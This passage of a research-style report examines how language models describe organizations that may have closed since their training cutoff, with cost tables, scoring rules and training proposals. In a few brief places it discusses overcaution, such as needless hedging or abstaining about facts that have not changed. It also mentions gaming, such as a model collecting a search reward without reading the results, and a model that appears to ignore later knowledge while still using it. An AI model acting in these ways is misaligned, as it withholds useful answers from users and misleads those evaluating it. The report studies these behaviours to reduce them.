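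The test should have each model answer every question with and without search. In the same study, seven model configurations judged only 46 to 58 percent of claims correctly without search, excluding abstentions. Search raised these scores by 27 to 42 points. Giving every model the same saved search results makes comparisons fair, while live search would be closer to what users see but harder to repeat.

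The right answer depends on what the model can find. If an organization has closed, a model without search should usually describe it as of a stated date, but a model whose search results include a closing notice should report the closure.

Every prompt should include the date, because a service may otherwise supply it for some models and not others. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5, reached through a reseller, knew the date in all seven checks when they hadn't provided it. Researchers should also ask each question several times, because answers vary between runs. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 80 questions three times each, and its three answers fell into the same category for only 56 percent of the questions.

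On the day of the test, someone would need to recheck whether each organization is open and which statements about it are still true. Walters and colleagues had to leave out 27 lists of statements about people who had died, because the statement included in each as outdated was still true after the person's death. Similarly, "The Harbour Institute began in 1998" would still be true after the institute closed.

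### Counting both errors

Suppose the test covers 100 closed and 900 open organizations, roughly the mix expected among 1,000 institutes after two years at an annual closure rate of 0.05. A selective model hedges on about 200 of the organizations, of which 70 are closed. It therefore makes 30 false-present errors and 130 needless hedges.

As before, one false-present error counts as much as r needless hedges. For comparison, one row shows the result if a model chose 200 organizations at random.

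| Strategy | False-present errors | Needless hedges | Cost at r = 5 | Cost at r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedge | 100 | 0 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Always hedge | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Hedge about 200 at random | 80 | 180 | 580 | 2,580 |
| Selective model | 30 | 130 | 280 | 1,030 |

At r = 5 the selective model is by far the best. At r = 30 constant hedging is slightly better, because the selective model's 30 remaining errors count so heavily. The selective model is the best of the four when r is between about 2 and 26.

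Plain accuracy would give a misleading ranking. If every flat statement about an open organization and every hedge about a closed one counts as correct, a model that never hedges scores 90 percent. The selective model scores only 84 percent, although at r = 5 its total penalty is little more than half that of the model that never hedges.

At r = 5, hedging at random scores worse than never hedging. A model that relied only on an organization's kind, age and prominence would do no better than random on a well-matched list, because closed and open organizations would not differ systematically in those features. To beat random choice without search, the model would need other signs, such as news of a lost grant or a newsletter that had stopped.

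Grading mistakes could distort these results. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to identify abstentions, and it was right on 88 percent of a sample that people had labelled. Suppose a grader misclassifies 12 percent of answers about closed organizations and the same share about open ones. The selective model would then appear to make about 207 needless hedges instead of 130, and 35 false-present errors instead of 30. Its weighted error total at r = 5 would rise from 280 to about 381. Most of the distortion comes from the open organizations because there are so many of them.

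People should check the grader separately on closed and open organizations, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also need a rule for general disclaimers, which a grader might wrongly accept as hedges. Walters and colleagues used software for clear-cut cases and let a language model pass answers but not fail them, so people decided the failures that needed judgement. Grading by hand is slow, and they did it for 4,108 answers.

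A test of a hundred closures would give only a rough estimate. If a model hedges on 70 of them, its true rate of hedging could plausibly be from 60 to 78 percent. The uncertainty is greater if many of the institutes closed for the same reason, such as losing a shared funder, because those cases are not independent.

Researchers should report both error rates as well as the total penalty. In this example, the selective model makes false-present errors on about 30 percent of closed organizations and hedges needlessly on about 14 percent of open ones. A developer can use these rates to estimate the penalty for other users and other kinds of organization. If only 2 percent of the organizations had closed and the error rates stayed the same, the selective model's penalty would be about 172 per 1,000 organizations at r = 5, compared with 100 for a model that never hedges.

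## How can a model be trained to be cautious in the right places?

A developer who can count a model's false-present errors and needless hedges can try to train it to make fewer of both. They can change the text the model first learns from, or train it later with example answers, rewards or corrections to single facts. Most experiments so far concern office-holders, employers and sports teams, so applying their findings to closures is an inference.

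### Text marked with its date

Training text usually isn't labeled with the date it was written. Dhingra and colleagues trained one model on news texts with the year in front of each, and another on the same texts without years. When they asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without dates named Janet Yellen, the previous chair, and the model with dates named Jerome Powell. The overall gain from adding years was small, from 26.6 to 28.2 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the right answers.

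The dates helped more with updating. When the researchers added news from 2019, the model trained with dates needed 10,000 further training steps on a mixture of old and new text to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. It forgot little about earlier years, and less than the model trained without dates.

Date labels might also give a model a rough date for its last evidence that an organization existed. If every present-tense description of the Harbour Institute in the training text had a label from 2024 or earlier, the model could learn to write "as of 2024". Dhingra and colleagues did not test this. A recent copy of an old description would also get a misleadingly recent label.

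Whether a model learns to use date labels seems to depend on the order of its training text. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on records of 25,000 invented people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models that read each person's records in date order performed well on the latest period but poorly on earlier ones, even when every record stated its year. Neighbouring records usually agreed, so the year hardly helped to predict the next detail. In shuffled text, records with different employers appeared close together, and the model had to use the year to tell them apart. This suggests mixing reports of an institute's closure with older descriptions of it.

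Training on data in date order also helps a model answer questions about recent years. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a six-billion-parameter model on web snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in order, without date labels, and compared it with a model trained on shuffled snapshots from 2020 to 2024. The two did about equally well on general language tests. On four-choice questions about 2024, the ordered model was right 38.6 percent of the time, while the shuffled one did little better than guessing.

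The ordered model was weaker on earlier years, scoring 32.4 percent for 2020. Averaging the parameters of its yearly versions made it worse on both years. Adding 2020 text at the end of training recovered a little of the older knowledge but lost some of the newer knowledge.

Training in date order might help a model learn about a closure reported shortly before its cutoff, but the newest snapshot also contains old pages that are still online. Small institutes would probably benefit least. In free-text answers about 2024, the model trained in date order scored about 0.4 out of 1 on the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 on the less popular half, even though the researchers had already discarded the most obscure subjects. They also left out questions that had no valid answer in a given year, and a closure produces questions of this kind.

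In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on separate two-year slices of web text and combined their predictions, switching off any model whose text was newer than the question's date. This reduced errors that relied on later knowledge by up to 15 percent, but the combination did 5.6 percent worse on general tests than one model trained on everything. The method would not solve the problem of closures. No model would be switched off for a question about today, so those trained while NEDA's helpline was open would still contribute to the answer.

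### Example answers

Fine-tuning on examples is much cheaper than pretraining. A developer writes questions with the answers the model should give, such as "As of late 2024, the Harbour Institute was running two fellowship programmes", and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The developer hopes the model will learn when to include a date, and not just what to write about the organizations in the examples.

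Examples that only correct the year are unlikely to be enough. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that changing the years in the examples changed the year a model stated but rarely the verb tense it used. The examples should therefore include descriptions of organizations in the desired wording.

A model may also copy the wording without learning the reason for it. If every example about a small institute begins with "as of", the model may attach the phrase to all small institutes, including those it has recent information about. If the dates come from an annotator's records rather than from text the model has read, the model may learn to invent plausible dates.

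To avoid this, the developer needs to know how recent the model's evidence is for each organization in the examples. The most direct method is to search the training text. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. They found that the latest was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's documented cutoff.

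They also tried a shortcut called a membership score, which uses a model's word probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a document. The scores mostly distinguished documents by period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, they did not separate those in the training data from the rest. A developer who wants to know whether a model was trained on an institute's closing notice will therefore have to search the training data for it. Someone without that data can get a rougher estimate by asking the model for dated facts about the institute.

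### Rewards for honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines whether training rewards caution. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of doubt both earn nothing. If 9.5 percent of institutes have closed, a model that always says "open" earns an average of 0.905 points per question, and expressing doubt can only lower its score.

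This may partly explain why the models with extra reasoning training in AbstentionBench abstained less, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. It gives the best average score to a model that states the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, use to grade forecasts:

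B = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 institutes the same probability of closure, and 95 of them have closed.

| Stated chance of closure | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 |
| 9.5% | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.905 |

If the stated chance of closure is 9.5 percent for every institute, each closed one adds (0.095 − 1)², or about 0.819, and each open one adds 0.095², or about 0.009. The average is 0.086, the lowest that any single stated chance can give.

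However, the honest answer scores only 0.009 better than a flat "open". The difference is the square of the true chance of closure, so at 26 percent it is 0.067. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore reward a model little for learning about small risks. The training set should include many organizations whose status is in substantial doubt, alongside the stable ones.

The score also needs to be compared with a baseline on the same questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 on forecasting questions about events after their cutoffs, where always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25 (lower is better). Always predicting the average closure rate would score 0.086 on the institutes, but that score looks much better only because closures are rare.

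Rewarding a model for the probability it states may not change how it writes. It could learn to report a 9.5 percent chance of closure when asked and still write "The Harbour Institute runs two programmes". Models showed a similar mismatch between the years they stated and the verb tenses they used. The grader should therefore score ordinary descriptions too, subtracting r points for a false-present error and one point for a needless hedge.

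Such a reward is noisy, because it penalizes a reasonable warning whenever the institute turns out to be open. The noise averages out over enough examples, but with only a few dozen closures, the model might learn features that those institutes happened to share. The developer could reduce the noise by grading against the estimated chance of closure instead of the outcome, but the model would then learn any errors in the estimate.

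### Training a model to search

A developer can also reward a model for searching when a fact is likely to have changed. Zhang and Choi tested this rule without training a model to follow it. Their system answered from memory, then searched a newer copy of Wikipedia if its duration predictor estimated at least a 50 percent chance that the fact had changed.

| Method | Questions searched | Correct answers |
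|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0% | 17.4% |
| Always search | 100% | 19.6% |
| Search when a change is likely | 45.7% | 20.5% |

The last two methods differ by about three answers on 322 questions, so the main benefit was avoiding more than half of the searches. The low scores show how weak these older systems were.

A 50 percent threshold would be far too high for closures. At the rates assumed for the Harbour Institute, the model would wait 28 months before checking the project, nearly five years before checking the director and almost 14 years before checking whether the institute was open. The threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a false-present error is 30 times as bad as having to search, and a search finds 80 percent of closures. Searching is worthwhile once the chance of closure exceeds 1 in 24, or about 4 percent, which happens after ten months. A drift probe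 could supply some of these estimates for facts like those it has learned from.

A model rewarded for searching could earn the reward without reading what it finds. The model that wrongly confirmed PayPal's former chief executive as the current one did search, but opened none of the results. The grader should score the final answer and subtract a small penalty for each search. Training should also include questions for which search is unavailable or returns only undated pages, so that the model practises stating what was true as of a given date when it can't establish what is true now.

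### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing changes a model's parameters to correct a particular fact. In one of Zhao and Zhu's examples, a person's employer changes from Google to PepsiCo, and training continues until the model assigns the new name a higher probability than the old one. Editing their smallest model took 88 steps when it had been trained on shuffled records and 51 when it had been trained on records in date order. Across model sizes and kinds of record, training in date order reduced the number of steps by 27 to 58 percent, both for corrections and for facts about new people.

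They explain the saving by dividing the initial gap between the old and new answers by the speed at which training closes it. In the smallest model, the gap was somewhat larger after ordered training, but the initial gradient, which sets the speed, was nearly three times as large.

Even 88 steps is little computation for one fact, so computation is not the main obstacle. Editing depends on somebody identifying the facts that need an update, as Zhang and Choi point out, so a developer can't edit in a closure that nobody has noticed.

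A closure is also harder to write as an edit than a change of employer, because there may be no new name to insert. Changing "The Harbour Institute is open" to "The Harbour Institute has closed" might still leave the model describing its director and programmes in the present tense. Editing suits the same cases as a line in a system prompt, such as when somebody has confirmed that a helpline has closed and its old number could do harm.

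### Why closures make awkward training data

A model's training text may already include closures from before the cutoff. If the model has learned that NEDA's helpline closed in 2023, its answer should include the closure. A training example with the answer "as of early 2023, NEDA ran a helpline" would teach the model to leave out information it has learned.

Closures from after the cutoff have the opposite problem. Suppose a developer collects 500 institutes that closed this year and trains the model to say that each has closed. The model may memorize them and pass a test on the same institutes without having learned anything about the next one to close. Worse, these examples would reward it for asserting closures that its data from before the cutoff couldn't have revealed, and it might start inventing closures for other organizations.

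A developer can write fine-tuning examples without revealing which organizations closed by basing each answer on the model's evidence, whatever happened later. If the model's latest information about two similar institutes is from late 2024, both answers should give the same description and date it to late 2024, even if one institute has since closed. The developer still needs to know which organizations closed to estimate closure rates, grade answers in reinforcement learning and test the trained model. The test must use organizations that weren't used in training.

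### Pretending that the cutoff was earlier

An earlier cutoff would provide many more known closures. If a model could set aside everything after 2020, closures from the next five years would all count as future events. At a closure rate of 0.05 a year, there would be about 221 closures among 1,000 institutes over those five years, compared with 49 in a single year.

The simplest approach is to tell the model to act as if its knowledge ended on a certain date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make that instruction more effective by having the model restate its cutoff in one sentence, briefly recall relevant facts with their years, and then answer.

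They tested this on 900 historical events whose dates Llama 3.3 70B knew. They set the pretended cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The plain instruction worked 72 percent of the time, and the two recall steps raised this to 89.5 percent. On harder questions, where later events mattered only indirectly, GPT-4o chose the right answer 50.5 percent of the time with the plain instruction and 66.4 percent with the recall steps. When asked to think step by step instead, it was right 25.1 percent of the time.

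The 89.5 percent figure should be read with some caution, because the right answer to every question about the 900 events was "no" under the pretended cutoff. A model that denied all events would have scored 100 percent, so the test can't show whether the prompt also made the model deny events from before that cutoff. For closures, the equivalent error would be treating an institute as unknown when the model had good evidence about it.

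Li and colleagues found that a model can appear to follow such an instruction while still benefiting from information it was told to ignore. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. The models still did better on questions about events before their real cutoffs than on questions about later events. The instruction reduced this advantage by 48 percent. Three models trained for reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others, although nearly all of their written reasoning appeared to stay within the date limit.

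The leak was smallest for business questions, where the instruction removed 91 percent of the advantage, and largest for politics, where it removed 33 percent. Knowledge of obscure closures might therefore leak less than knowledge of famous ones. But famous closures have the best records, so a developer would find them most easily.

A leak would damage training as well as testing. Suppose a model pretends that it is 2020 but remembers that an institute closed in 2022. It would hedge about the right institute, but only because it remembers the closure, and the reward would strengthen its use of that memory. The model would then fail on closures after its real cutoff, because it has no memory of them.

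A developer could test training for caution on models with real earlier cutoffs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series in which each yearly version continues training on that year's text only, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that follow instructions, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The developer could train the 2015 version to hedge about whether organizations still exist, then test it on closures from 2016 onwards. These models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, so a method that works on them may behave differently in a large assistant. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) covers date-limited models with up to four billion parameters and reports that greater size substantially narrows their gap with ordinary models.

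Researchers should also compare the score of a model trained on closures with that of a date-limited model on the same organizations, because the trained model could reach an AUROC above 0.5 by luck. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent in a given quarter, supplying only the date. A version with a 2011 cutoff reached an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about, because its guesses happened to fit patterns in the dates.

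### A recipe for the training set

The following procedure is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested as a whole. The developer would first sample organizations by type and by the date of the model's latest evidence about them, so that each type includes both recent and old evidence. The sample should include companies, charities, university centres and public agencies, as well as posts and projects. Before writing an example, the developer would check whether the model's knowledge already includes a closure, a merger or a new name.

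The model should next estimate each organization's chance of closure from its age, its type, the time since the last evidence that it was operating, and any known end date for a grant or project. The wording of the answer should then reflect that chance and what the user plans to do. The examples are set in late 2026, and every organization in them except NEDA is invented.

| Organization and request | Chance of closure | Answer to train on |
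|---|---|---|
| Old national university, last evidence 2024; general question | 0.02% | "It teaches history and law." |
| Harbour Institute, last evidence late 2024; general question | 9.5% | "It studies fisheries. As of late 2024 it was running two fellowship programmes." |
| Harbour Institute, same evidence; user plans to apply | 9.5% | The same, with advice to find this year's call for applications first |
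| Company that was new in late 2024; general question | 31% | "As of late 2024 it sold boat sensors. It was very new then and may not have lasted." |
| NEDA's helpline; model knows of the closure | Known | "The helpline closed in 2023, but the charity was still open when I last had news of it." |

Stable organizations should make up a large share of the set, at least as large as their share of users' real questions, and the model should describe them plainly. Otherwise the model could do well by adding a date to every description.

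Training examples should also vary the date of the conversation, because a model should be more cautious about the same evidence the longer it stays in use. Pairs of examples could differ only in today's date, with a plain answer for the earlier date and an answer that gives the date of its information for the later one. This would teach the model to respond to elapsed time and not to a particular name.

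Following Zhao and Zhu's approach, a developer could invent institutes with complete histories, some ending without an announcement, and train a small model on their newsletters and reports. The model couldn't have learned what happened to them from other text, and the developer would know each institute's last evidence date exactly. The developer would still need real organizations, because invented records are unlikely to reproduce the uneven way people write about closures.

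For the final test, the developer should hold out whole types of organization. If the training set contains charities and companies, the test might use museums and sports clubs. Testing only on unfamiliar charities could reward a model for learning that small charities need a hedge. A good result on museums would be better evidence that the model was using the age of its information.

### When caution spreads too far

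Training a model to express doubt about some organizations could make it doubt others that it knows well. GPT-4's abstentions on questions whose answers had not changed are a reason for concern, but Zhang and Choi note that their cause is not public, so the abstentions can't be attributed to a particular kind of training. The OLMo 2 models are a partial counterexample, because after fine-tuning they declined many questions about changing facts but also gave more up-to-date answers.

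Training a model to be cautious about closed institutes might also make it refuse questions about open ones, if the training strengthened something like the "unknown name" feature that Ferrando and colleagues studied. Their experiment altered the model's activations directly, so it shows that such a general effect is possible, but not that training would cause it.

Rewards can counter this by penalizing both false-present errors and needless hedges. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 institutes. Its evidence is one year old for half of them and six years old for the rest, and the penalty for a false-present error is ten times that for a needless hedge. If institutes close at a rate of 0.05 a year, a model that never hedges has a total penalty of 1,540. Hedging about every institute reduces it to 846, and hedging only about those with old evidence reduces it to 614. Training with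 this reward should therefore favour selective caution, provided the model can tell old evidence from new.

The reward can only correct mistakes that occur in training. If the training set contains no universities, nothing discourages the model from hedging about Oxford. A developer who trains with a balanced reward but then releases the version with the highest plain accuracy could also undo much of the benefit.

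### Training, prompting or searching

Training, a general rule in the system prompt and web search have different strengths.

| | Cost | Coverage | With search switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Minutes to write, but the model reads it in every conversation | Any organization, in products that include the prompt | Still applies |
| Training | Data, computing and tests for each new model | Any organization, if the skill generalizes | Still applies |
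| Search | Time and money for each question | Organizations with useful evidence online | No help |
| Editing | Small for each fact, plus the work of finding it | Only the facts edited | Still applies |

A developer would sensibly start with a prompt rule, because it takes little work to add and is easy to remove if it makes the model hedge too often. But the rule relies on judgement that the model may lack, and companies that build on the API may not include it. Training could improve that judgement in every product that uses the model, but a mistake in the training set would also affect every product and take longer to correct.

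Search is the only one of these methods that can find a closure after the cutoff without someone supplying it to the model, but it does not make a model well calibrated. When Zhang and Choi gave one system a newer copy of Wikipedia, it answered slightly more questions correctly, but its calibration error was still 0.370. They had reached a much lower error, 0.235, with the old copy by lowering the system's confidence. A model that searches still needs to judge how much doubt remains when it finds nothing.

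Developers should test whether a trained model is cautious with search switched off as well as on. A model that has learned to look up every small institute may seem careful until a company disables search. If it then describes the Harbour Institute in the present tense without saying that the institute may have closed, it hasn't learned to be cautious when it can't search.
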